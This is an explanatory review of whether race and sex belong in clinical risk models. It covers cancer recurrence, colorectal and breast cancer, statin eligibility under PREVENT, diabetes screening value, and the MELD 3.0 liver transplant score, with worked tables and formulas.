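| Recurrence if marked high risk / low risk | Race omitted | Race included | Race interacts with every input | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.0% / 1.2% | 13.3% / 2.4% | 13.3% / 2.5% | 13.6% / 2.5% |
| Black | 20.1% / 4.4% | 18.1% / 4.6% | 20.2% / 3.9% | 19.2% / 4.4% |
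| Hispanic | 16.9% / 6.4% | 16.3% / 6.1% | 15.0% / 8.8% | 14.8% / 8.8% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 16.3% / 4.0% | 14.4% / 1.3% | 15.4% / 3.3% | 15.2% / 4.2% |

Hispanic patients whom the model without race marked as low risk had a 6.4% chance of recurrence, which is above the high-risk threshold. Including race hardly changed that figure.

Including race most clearly improved calibration for Black patients. Khor and colleagues measured calibration with a slope, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. The model without race had a slope of 1.00 in the whole cohort but 1.51 among Black patients, so its predictions were too high for Black patients at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Including race lowered their slope to 1.09.

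The two more elaborate models came closest to equal false negative rates, but they missed more recurrences overall and ranked patients less accurately in every group. They had too little data. Only nine Black patients and nine Asian and Pacific Islander patients had recorded nerve invasion, so a separate model for either group must estimate its effect from nine people. Estimates from so few cases mostly reflect chance, and they make predictions too extreme. In the model with all the interactions, the calibration slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients fell to 0.58. Such models might help in a larger study.

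Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, but some of their evidence is weaker than that suggests. They count a narrower gap in AUC between groups as an improvement. The model without race had its highest AUC, 0.79, among Black patients, and the gap narrowed mainly because including race lowered this to 0.76. Including race also widened the gap in false positive rates between the best and worst groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which rises with each recurrence a model catches and falls a little with each unnecessary follow-up. It was slightly higher without race for White and Black patients, and slightly higher with race for Hispanic and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

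The intervals are also wide, running from 2.1% to 15.5% for the unaware model's false negative rate among Black patients. All the patients had insurance and belonged to one health system, but the underlying difference in recurrence has also been found elsewhere. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Guideline-Concordant Care and Clinical Outcomes after Surgical Resection* (2025) found earlier and more frequent recurrence among Black patients at another cancer centre, even though all groups received recommended care equally often.

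### When a blank family history means different things

The recurrence models treated clinical facts as equally reliable in every patient's record. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer, for which this is doubtful. People whose parents or siblings had the disease are more likely to develop it, but a doctor learns about those relatives only by asking, and the patient may not know.

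How often patients' records include a family history of cancer varies a great deal between groups. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two health systems. At University of Utah Health, 42.8% of White patients had some family history of cancer on file, compared with 17.3% of Black patients. At NYU Langone Health, it was 33.8% of White patients and 24.4% of Black patients. In both systems, English speakers were about twice as likely as Spanish speakers to have a family history of cancer on file. Some of the blanks are correct because the family had no cancer. But Black patients were also less likely to have a family history of any kind on file, which suggests that staff had asked them less often or recorded less of what they said.

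Zink and colleagues used a cohort of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in twelve southern and neighbouring states, most of whom had joined through community health centres. Black participants made up 69.1% of the cohort and were slightly more likely than White participants to develop colorectal cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). Yet they were less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). The main analysis treated "don't know" as no known family history.

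When a White participant's family history is blank, it usually means that no close relative had colorectal cancer. A blank is more likely to miss an affected relative when the participant is Black, so it should lower the predicted risk less. A model without race has to treat both blanks the same way. Zink and colleagues compared such a model with one that added a term for Black race and another for the combination of Black race and a reported family history. The first term lets the predicted risk for a blank history differ between the groups, and the second lets the predicted risk for a reported history differ.

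In the unaware model, a reported history raised the odds of cancer by 26% for everyone. In the aware model, it raised them by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. Among people with no reported history, Black participants had 38% higher odds than White participants. The table shows what these results imply for people whose other inputs are the same. The figures for the unaware model are approximate because they rest on the assumption that the model averages the two groups, weighted by size.

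| Relative odds of cancer | Aware model | Unaware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| White, reported history | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Black, reported history | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The unaware model therefore underestimated risk for Black participants with no reported history and overestimated it for White participants with none. Since more than nine in ten people had no reported history, it underestimated risk for Black participants as a whole. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the cohort that the unaware model ranked highest, less than their share of the full cohort, and 74.4% of the half that the aware model ranked highest. The results were similar when Zink and colleagues looked only at the top 25%, 10%, 5% or 1%. The AUC for Black participants was 0.608 in the unaware model and only slightly higher, 0.611, in the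 aware model. Raising every Black participant's risk by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, so only the second term could improve the AUC.

Missing histories can account for only a small part of this. If 8.4% of Black participants also had an affected relative, about 2.7% of those with blank entries would have one. That would raise the average risk in that group by about 2%, far short of 38%. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that the 38% probably has several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. Missing entries also would not make the reported histories uninformative. That would happen only if some reports were wrong, perhaps because a relative had a different cancer, or if family history mattered less among people whose risk is high for other reasons. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded family history in other ways and when they added education,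 income and insurance to the model.

The race-aware model is better calibrated regardless of why the records differ, because it is fitted to the cancers that occurred. But it applies the group's average to each member, so a Black patient who knows that her father had colon cancer gets almost no increase in her predicted risk. A race term also doesn't correct the prediction for a White patient who speaks little English and was never asked about relatives.

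A radiologist's score, like a patient's answer, can mean different things in different racial groups. Radiologists grade suspicious areas on prostate scans from 1 to 5 using PI-RADS, a system that does not consider race. *Evaluating PI-RADS lesions and clinically significant prostate cancer* (2025) reports that Black men with a grade of 3 or 4 had 20% higher odds of clinically significant cancer than White men with the same grade, while none of the grade 3 areas in Asian men proved cancerous.

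### Breast, lung and prostate cancer

A much larger study of breast cancer confirms that leaving out race can cause serious miscalibration. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries, offers a calculator for the risk of advanced breast cancer, which women and doctors can use to decide how often to screen. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, refitted it without race on data from 931,186 women. Among those screened every year, the number of advanced cancers the new version predicted was 61% of the actual number for Black women and 128% for Asian women. The original version's predictions matched the actual number in every group, but a regression with a term for each group automatically does this in the data used to fit it.

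The original calculator classified 75.3% of Black women who later developed advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, while the version without race classified only 47.5% that way. For Asian women, who have the lowest rate of advanced cancer, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. The original is well calibrated for Asian women but still misses nearly all their advanced cancers, because so few Asian women reach the threshold used for all women. Removing race lowered the overall AUC only from 0.682 to 0.677, so a developer who checked only AUC would have thought race unnecessary.

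A race term raises predictions for groups with more recorded cases and lowers them for groups with fewer. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026), a study of emergency departments, adding race increased the false negative rate from 46% to 57% for Black patients and from 51% to 61% for Hispanic patients. If doctors had been sending home patients who should have been admitted, the race term would also have reproduced that bias in the labels.

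Race can both raise and lower the estimate from a single model. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, studied a tool that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from lung screening, based on their risk of dying of lung cancer and their life expectancy. Compared with White people who have the same history of smoking and illness, African Americans have a 48% higher rate of lung cancer death, which increases the benefit of screening, and a 22% higher rate of death from any cause, which reduces that benefit. When they removed race from both parts of the model, the number of eligible African Americans fell by 39%, while the number of eligible Hispanic Americans rose by 108% and the number of eligible Asian Americans by 73%.

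They then tried keeping race but calculating life expectancy twice for each person from a minority group, once with their actual race and once as if they were White, and using whichever result showed the greater gain. Nobody lost eligibility, and the number of eligible African Americans rose by 13%. The reasoning is that people should not be disqualified from more care because poor access to care has shortened their life expectancy. This is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from accuracy statistics, and applying it requires knowing the person's race.

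*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in which developers use race to train a model but not to make predictions. The data covered 418,968 men whose prostates had been removed. A neural network whose inputs included insurance and the income and education levels of the patient's area, but not race, still underestimated Black patients' risk. Among the men it placed in the highest quarter of risk, Black men died sooner than the others.

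Do and colleagues then trained two alternatives. One penalised the network when a group's average predicted risk differed from the overall average, which is odd because Black men's actual risk is higher. The other concentrated training on whichever group the network currently fitted worst. With either method, survival within each risk category no longer differed clearly by race. The second method raised the concordance index, which like the AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, from 0.678 to 0.696 for Black men and lowered it from 0.699 to 0.693 for White men. But predicted and observed survival still differed by an average of about 43 percentage points across the whole cohort, almost the same as before, so these models might help to rank patients but could not accurately estimate a man's chance of survival.

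### Whether better data would make race unnecessary

An obvious objection to including race in a model is that it stands in for facts a clinic could collect. If staff asked every patient about family history and recorded the answers accurately, a blank family history field would mean the same thing for everyone. If records also described patients' circumstances, race might add nothing to the model's predictions.

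Recent findings from a statewide registry support this. *Individual income and race-associated differences in prostate cancer mortality* (2025) found that Black men were 45% more likely than White men to die of prostate cancer after adjustment for age and year of diagnosis. Adjusting for characteristics of the cancer as well reduced the difference to 16%, and adding insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and home value reduced it to 10%. The remaining difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval includes differences as large as 24%. Home value is more informative about a particular patient than the area averages that Do and colleagues used, and their use of those averages might be why their network still underestimated Black men's risk.

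In *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study*, Scott, Terry and Gu (2026) compared 11,617 women with breast cancer to 34,810 without it. They replaced race in their models with neighbourhood deprivation and women's own descriptions of where they lived. The share of cancers among the women in the top fifth of predicted risk changed by less than four percentage points. Race explained only 12% of the variation in deprivation and 4% or less of the variation in the other measures, so the new inputs were not simply proxies for race.

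But none of these models predicted well. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.62, and removing an input makes little difference when the whole set is barely better than chance. Matching the two groups on age contributed to the poor performance by removing one of the strongest predictors. About two-thirds of the women had not answered the neighbourhood questions, so Scott and colleagues had to estimate their answers. The design also cannot show whether a model gets the absolute risk right for each group, and the larger breast cancer study found harm from errors in absolute risk.

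The reply to the objection is that doctors have to treat current patients using the records available now. Zink and colleagues also want better data, but until clinics have it, a model that omits race will underestimate some Black patients' risk. Khor and colleagues likewise describe including race as a short-term measure that does not address the causes of unequal recurrence. Developers can refit the model as the records improve and drop the race term once predictions are equally accurate without it, but they can test this only if the records still include patients' race.

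## Heart disease and diabetes risk, and what a better prediction is worth

The cancer studies counted the patients whom a model would put on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers working on heart disease and diabetes have also estimated how much those patients would lose, which is often less than the prediction errors suggest.

### From the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT

American doctors decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, partly by estimating the patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. An early calculator, the Framingham Risk Score, did not use race. Coots, Linn and colleagues recount in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that researchers worried about the conditions it ignored, especially heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the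 American Heart Association recommended a successor, the pooled cohort equations. These have separate formulas for each sex and for Black and White patients. Their other inputs are age, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking, so they also left out heart failure. The guidelines usually recommended a statin when a patient's ten-year risk reached 7.5%.

Developers fitted the equations to five older research cohorts, and the equations became less accurate as smoking declined and treatment improved. By the time the two societies replaced them, the equations were overestimating risk by 40% to 80%, according to Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*.

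The Heart Association released the replacement, called PREVENT, in 2023. It dropped race, added kidney function, and gave separate estimates for heart failure and for 30-year risk. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that its developers used records from 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. Doctors can also enter a long-term measure of blood sugar, the amount of protein in the urine, and the patient's postcode, which the calculator converts into a Social Deprivation Index for the area. The base equation works without the index, so a doctor who skips the postcode gets a prediction that uses neither race nor the index. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* therefore overstates the index's role when it describes it as replacing race. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*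 points out that the developers had to build the version with the index on a smaller set of patients.

PREVENT seems to predict well across racial and ethnic groups without using race. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, and it outperformed the pooled cohort equations overall and within racial and ethnic groups. Its developers also report adequate calibration for Black adults. If that holds up, PREVENT differs from the breast cancer calculator, which predicted far too few advanced cancers among Black women once race was removed. A likely reason is that blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function already account for much of the difference in heart risk between Black and White adults, leaving less for a race term to explain.

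### How much of the change came from dropping race

Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, calculated what would happen if doctors switched to PREVENT but kept the old thresholds. They used 7,765 adults from NHANES, the government health survey, to represent the country. The number of people taking or eligible for statins would fall by 14.3 million, and for blood-pressure drugs by 2.6 million. Over ten years this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Changes With PREVENT Risk Equations* (2024), there would also be 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes, because statins slightly raise the risk of it.

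Black adults would lose eligibility more often than White adults, mostly because a larger share of them had qualified for a statin in the first place, rather than because race was removed. A cut that fell equally on everyone who qualified would still remove a larger share of the Black population. The second row of the table, calculated from Diao and colleagues' figures, covers only people who were not taking statins and had qualified because of their predicted risk.

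| Loss of eligibility with PREVENT at the old thresholds | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Statins, as a share of all adults in the group | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Statins, as a share of untreated adults who had qualified on risk | 76% | 74% |
| Blood-pressure drugs, as a share of all adults in the group | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Average risks show the same pattern. In *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, switching to PREVENT lowered the mean estimated ten-year risk from 8.0% to 4.3% among all adults and from 10.9% to 5.1% among Black adults. If the mean for Black adults had fallen by the same proportion as the overall mean, it would have been about 5.9%. So about 0.8 of the 5.8 percentage-point drop is specific to Black adults, probably because PREVENT leaves out race.

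A cleaner test removes race from the old equations and changes nothing else. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, did this by averaging each person's predictions across races, weighted by each race's share among people with the same other risk factors. The resulting model underestimated risk for Black adults, but 98% of people got the same statin recommendation as before. This test treats the old race-specific predictions as correct, which they were not, so it measures how much race mattered within the pooled cohort equations and is a poor guide to anyone's true risk. Still, removing race changed only 2% of recommendations, so it cannot be the main reason why three-quarters of the untreated people who had qualified on risk would no longer qualify; most of that change came from the newer data.

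### What the guidelines did with the thresholds

Diao and colleagues' projection assumed that the thresholds would stay the same, but the committees that adopted PREVENT changed them. Under the 2017 blood-pressure guideline, people with mildly raised pressure qualified for drugs if the pooled cohort equations put their risk at 10% or more. The 2025 guideline sets the threshold at 7.5% on PREVENT, which also counts the risk of heart failure. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Thresholds*, estimate that eligibility rose from 36.4% of adults to 36.6%. About 101,000 people lost eligibility, 41% of them Black, and about 523,000 gained it, 16% of them Black. Black adults were heavily over-represented among those who lost eligibility, but about twice as many Black adults gained it as lost it. These national estimates come from a very small number of survey participants, so the exact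 proportions are unreliable.

The cholesterol guideline of March 2026 lowered the threshold for intermediate risk to 5% on PREVENT and let doctors consider the 30-year risk of adults under 60. Spitz and colleagues found that statin eligibility rose from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults, an increase of 11.2 million people, whereas the earlier projection had forecast a loss of 14.3 million. When they reversed the guideline's changes one at a time, they found that the 30-year risk accounted for about two-thirds of the newly eligible. Only 2.1% of adults lost eligibility. Black adults made up 16% of those who did, compared with 10% of the sample, but the interval around the 16% runs from 8% to 29%, so the difference may be due to chance. Spitz and colleagues warn that the model may still underestimate risk for some Black adults if it misses the effects of social adversity, and they suggest the optional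 deprivation index as a partial remedy. For most patients, the committee's choice of threshold has mattered far more than the developers' decision to leave race out of the model.

### Diabetes screening without race

Screening for type 2 diabetes uses a cheap blood test that benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) fitted two models to data from about 18,000 adults in NHANES, one using age and body-mass index and the other adding race and ethnicity.

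The unaware model made large errors. Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes about 2% of the time, so its predictions would have ruled out a test that would have benefited them. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic adults. White adults with a predicted risk of 2% had diabetes just under 1.5% of the time, and some with even lower risks would have had an unnecessary test. The errors persisted when Coots and colleagues added sex, waist size, family history, income, insurance and several other variables, but adding race corrected most of them.

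Yet the two models produced the same recommendation for 84% of Asian adults, 93% of White adults, 96% of Hispanic adults and 97% of Black adults.

### The value of a prediction near the threshold

Economists have a general argument for keeping race in such models. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that patients of every race do better when a doctor who wants the best outcome for each patient takes race into account along with everything else. Let b be the benefit of treating or testing someone who has the disease, and c the cost of doing so for anyone, including side effects and lost time. The expected gain from treating a patient with risk p is bp − c, so a doctor should treat when p is above c/b. Where A is race and X is everything else the doctor knows, the average gains with and without race are

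with race: E[max(0, b · P(Y = 1 | X, A) − c)]

without race: E[max(0, b · P(Y = 1 | X) − c)]

The first can never be smaller than the second, because a doctor who knows A can ignore it and decide as before, and will change that decision only if the patient's risk lies on the other side of c/b. This is true for each group separately, so no group is made worse off to benefit another.

Coots and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. At a risk of exactly c/b, which they call the point of indifference, the expected benefit of treatment equals its cost. A better prediction changes the decision only for patients the old one put on the wrong side of this point. Most of these patients are close to it, so they gain little.

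This example uses numbers from Coots and colleagues' diabetes study. Suppose a screening test costs $100, including time off work, and finding a case of diabetes is worth $7,000. Screening then breaks even at a diabetes risk of 100 ÷ 7,000, or 1.43%. The first patient below has the risks found in the study, and the other two are invented.

| Patient | Prediction without race | True risk | Advice without race | Value of a test at the true risk | Loss from the wrong advice |
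|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.0% | 2.0% | No test | $140 − $100 = $40 | $40 |
| White | 1.6% | 1.2% | Test | $84 − $100 = −$16 | $16 |
| Asian, older and heavier | 5.0% | 8.0% | Test | $560 − $100 = $460 | None |

The third patient has by far the most to gain from a test. The model's prediction is off by three percentage points, but the advice is still right.

Coots and colleagues estimate that including race gains about $1.50 per person across the whole population. The average gain was $7.70 for Asian adults, $1.60 for White adults, and about five cents for Hispanic and Black adults. Dividing by the share of each group whose advice changed gives about $48 per affected Asian adult and $23 per affected White adult, similar to the losses in the table.

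The 2025 paper reports similar results for three other conditions. Its unit of measurement is the benefit of treating one person who has the disease or would later develop it.

| Condition | People given the same advice with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |
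| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |

Including race adds about half a percent to what the model already achieves for heart disease and over 4% for breast cancer, where the total is very small. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

These findings are about particular diseases and are not mathematically guaranteed to hold for others. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with the same profile, an unaware model left 200 people in group B untreated although their 12% risk was above the 7.5% threshold. If 7.5% is the point of indifference, each of them loses 4.5% of the benefit of treating a true case. Together they lose the benefit of treating nine true cases, or 90 per 10,000 patients, which is 45 times the figure for heart disease. The loss is so large because the groups' risks differ twofold and every patient's prediction is close to the threshold.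 A developer has to check how many real patients are in that position.

Including race in diabetes screening would be worth an average of only $1.50 per adult, but that adds up to $150 million for every 100 million adults. Coots and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out the harms of including race, such as damage to patients' trust or the impression that race is a biological cause of disease. Nobody has measured these harms, but the estimate shows how large they would have to be to justify leaving race out.

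### Where the argument can fail

Both sides assume that the aware model's predictions are the patients' true risks. Label bias makes this assumption false, and Coots and colleagues acknowledge that an aware model might then be worse than an unaware one, as in the earlier example of missed diagnoses. Their diabetes models were less vulnerable to label bias because NHANES participants take a blood test, which also finds cases that doctors have missed.

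A risk estimate can also be accurate for the patients in the data but not for others. The heart-failure score that adds points for "nonblack" patients reflects lower hospital mortality among the Black patients its developers studied. Coots, Linn and colleagues suggest that the Black patients admitted to the cardiology service may have been unusually well cared for, because patients who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted there and Black patients were less likely to have seen one. The same score could underestimate Black patients' risk of death in a hospital that serves mainly poor patients.

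Even with sound records, a race term can make predictions worse for some of the people it describes. *When Personalization Harms* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2023) shows that adding a group attribute can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate for particular groups, and reports cases in clinical prediction tasks. This can happen when a model is too simple for the pattern in the data. Suppose men and women in group A, 400 of each, all have a 5% risk. In group B, the 150 women have a 10% risk and the 50 men have a 5% risk. A linear model that knows only a patient's sex correctly predicts 5% for all men. If the developer adds a single term for group B, the model has to raise the prediction by the same amount for both sexes in that group, so it overestimates the men's risk.

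| Group and sex | True risk | Model with sex only | Model with sex and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, women | 5% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| A, men | 5% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| B, women | 10% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| B, men | 5% | 5.0% | 8.2% |

The new model is better for the women in both groups and right on average for group B. But at a threshold of 7.5%, it would recommend unnecessary treatment for all the men in group B. Letting the effect of group differ by sex would solve the problem here, but allowing such differences for every combination of inputs takes more data than small groups provide, as the colorectal cancer models showed. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend training a second model without the attribute and checking that each group does better when the attribute is included. The economists' argument still holds for true risks, but a doctor has only the model's estimates.

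A race coefficient estimated in one cohort evidently does not guarantee that a diabetes score will be calibrated in another population. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) compared average predictions for American adults with the national rate of new diagnoses in the following years. This is a rough standard, because national rates count only diagnosed cases and nobody followed the survey participants themselves. The ARIC score, which includes race, overestimated the risk 2.3-fold for White adults and 1.2-fold for Black adults. A score without race, from the Framingham Offspring study, predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults in the 1999–2000 survey would develop diabetes within eight years. The recorded figures were 5% and 8%.

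The claim that patients near a threshold have little to gain assumes that the threshold is set where the benefits and harms of treatment balance for them. This is doubtful for statins. The people who would have lost eligibility under PREVENT at 7.5% had a median predicted risk of 5.3%. Diao and colleagues estimate that losing treatment would have led to nearly two extra heart attacks or strokes for each case of diabetes avoided. Unless taking a daily pill is a heavy burden, many of these people stood to benefit from statins, and the committee's later move to a 5% threshold is consistent with that. How low the threshold should go is still open. HCPLive (2025) reports an analysis in which statins lowered ten-year risk by less than two percentage points for people whose risk was between 3% and 4.9%, though the researchers added that wider use might be justified because statins are safe and cheap.

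Some proposals would equalize treatment rates by moving thresholds away from the point of indifference. Coots, Linn and colleagues calculated what this would mean for lung cancer screening, where the recommended threshold is a 2% risk. At that level, 74% of the Black participants in their data would qualify, compared with 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. Screening 62% of every group would mean raising the threshold to 2.6% for Black participants, which would deny scans to some who would benefit, and lowering it to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian participants, many of whom would face biopsies for little reason. Manski (2025) argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that equal treatment rates will produce unequal health if a treatment works better in some groups than in others.

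*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) limits the case for including race to decisions in which doctor and patient both want an accurate estimate. When patients compete for something scarce, such as a donated organ, everyone wants a high score, and those turned away may strongly prefer to receive it. In the 2025 analysis, adding race would be worth about 80 per 10,000 to Black patients if only the quarter of adults at highest risk could have statins.

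### Judging a calculator by its consequences

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare the original and race-free versions of the calculator for urinary infections in small children, based on 292 children. If the calculator gives a risk of at least 2%, the doctor collects urine through a catheter, which is unpleasant for the child.

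The new version was fairer by the usual measure, narrowing the gap in false negative rates between Black children and others from 44 percentage points to 14. Unlike in the adult studies, many decisions changed. Among 112 Black children, 27 more would get a catheter and 7 would no longer get one. Among 180 other children, 8 more would get one and 35 would no longer get one. But the average expected utility, which scores the consequences of these decisions from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in utility between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, a change that chance could easily explain.

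Anderson and colleagues conclude that equalising errors did not equalise outcomes, but their measure of outcomes is too narrow to support this. It counts only medical bills, so a missed infection costs $900 for a second emergency visit and about $4 for antibiotics, with nothing added for the child's pain or lasting kidney damage. They also adjusted the formula so that either decision scores the same at the 2% threshold, which means that changing a decision near it has almost no effect on the measured outcome. And because the new version added two medical inputs when race was removed, the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing race from the effect of adding those inputs.

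## A liver transplant score that added sex to correct a disparity

Most of the reforms described so far removed race from a formula, but the United States added sex to the score that ranks candidates for liver transplants. The score had ignored sex for two decades before the country adopted a version in 2023 that gives women extra points. A donated liver usually goes to one person, so a candidate's score matters only in comparison with other people's. If the score is a point too low for every woman, men who are less ill will move ahead of them, and correcting it will move some men down.

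### How a score without sex put women lower on the list

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, has ranked American candidates since 2002. It predicts the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant, on a scale from 6 to 40. Stanford Medicine's *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants* (2022) lists its three original inputs: bilirubin, which shows liver damage; creatinine, which reflects kidney function; and the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the formula as

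MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Any of the three results below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0. In 2016 the transplant network added blood sodium (Na), which falls in advanced liver disease:

MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − Na) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − Na)

Women tend to have less muscle than men, so at the same kidney function their creatinine is lower and they get fewer points. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, a German study, compared transplant recipients who were not on dialysis. The women had lower creatinine than the men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but worse estimated kidney function (52 against 69 mL/min). Correcting the women's creatinine for sex raised it to 1.19 mg/dL, which would have added about 1.7 points to the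 original score. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, the transplant network's briefing on the reform, puts the loss at 1 to 2.4 points.

Women also faced two disadvantages unrelated to creatinine. They are smaller on average, and many donated livers are too big for them. Patients with liver cancer, more of whom are men, could receive extra priority as an exception to the formula. Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) reports a study by Locke and colleagues in which women were 8.6% more likely than men to die on the waiting list and 14.4% less likely to receive a liver from a deceased donor. Heimbach, who helped develop the new score, told Healio that creatinine was the main cause of the disparity.

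A faulty score can do more harm when an allocation system relies on it more heavily. *Sex Differences in Excess Mortality Among Waitlisted Kidney, Heart, and Liver Transplant* found that the pattern of sex disparity changed after 2012, when new rules gave high-scoring patients access to livers from a wider area. It suggests that these rules may have directed livers to men instead of women when the men's scores were higher only because of their sex.

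### The MELD 3.0 formula

W. Ray Kim and colleagues published MELD 3.0 in 2021, and the network adopted it on 13 July 2023. The formula is

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 [if female] + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − Na) − 0.24 × (137 − Na) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Albumin is a protein made by the liver, and a low level suggests that the liver is failing. Some doctors objected to including albumin because an infusion can raise it temporarily, and they feared that colleagues might withhold infusions to keep a patient's score high. The last albumin term reduces albumin's influence when creatinine is high. The new formula also lowers the cap on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0, so a man with a creatinine level of 4.0 no longer gains points over a woman with similar kidney function and a level of 3.1.

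Kim and colleagues estimated the 1.33 points by fitting the formula to the survival of adults who joined the waiting list between 2016 and 2018. In that group, women died more often than men with the same blood results. In the survival formula given in the University of Washington's *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) 3.0 for ages 12 and older*, 1.33 points correspond to a death rate about 27% higher.

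The table compares three invented patients, all aged 55, with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5, a sodium of 134 and an albumin of 3.0. The first two have identical blood results. The third has the same kidney function as the man, according to the 2021 kidney equation.

| Patient | Creatinine | Estimated kidney function | MELD-Na | MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.2 | 71 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
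| Woman, same blood results | 1.2 | 53 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Woman, same kidney function | 0.95 | 71 | 17.6 | 18.6 |

MELD-Na gives the first two patients the same score even though the woman's kidneys are working less well. MELD 3.0, rounded to whole numbers, gives the woman 20 and the man 19, which correspond to 90-day risks of death of about 5.3% and 4.5%.

The third patient's deficit shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.5. At higher creatinine levels, a woman with the same kidney function as a man and an albumin of 3.0 loses about 2.5 points through creatinine and gets only 1.33 back, partly because MELD 3.0 gives creatinine more weight than the original formula did. The correction may still be large enough, because a man and a woman with equal kidney function may not have the same risk of death.

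The network gives the 1.33 points to both boys and girls who join the list at ages 12 to 17, because it found no sex difference in deaths at that age. For adults, hospitals complete a field called "Sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation". A transgender woman taking feminising hormones, for example, can be recorded as female. The committee considered defining the category by testosterone level or time on hormones, but left the decision to the transplant programme in consultation with the candidate. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, call the new field a critical step towards equity.

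### What the simulations predicted

Before the new score was adopted, Kim and colleagues compared it with the old one in patients whose data they had not used to fit the formula. Cafarella reports that 543 women (16.7%) moved to a higher score band and only 23 moved to a lower one. Among the 221 women who died, 33 more moved up than down, compared with a net 12 among the men who died. As with the breast cancer calculator, the change mattered a great deal to one group but had little effect on overall ranking, and the concordance index rose only from 0.862 to 0.869.

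The developers also simulated three years of transplants and predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list under MELD 3.0, compared with 7,850 under MELD-Na. A separate simulation by the national transplant registry predicted equal transplant rates for men and women but no clear change in total deaths. The main expected benefit of MELD 3.0 was therefore a fairer distribution of livers, with a small reduction in deaths at best.

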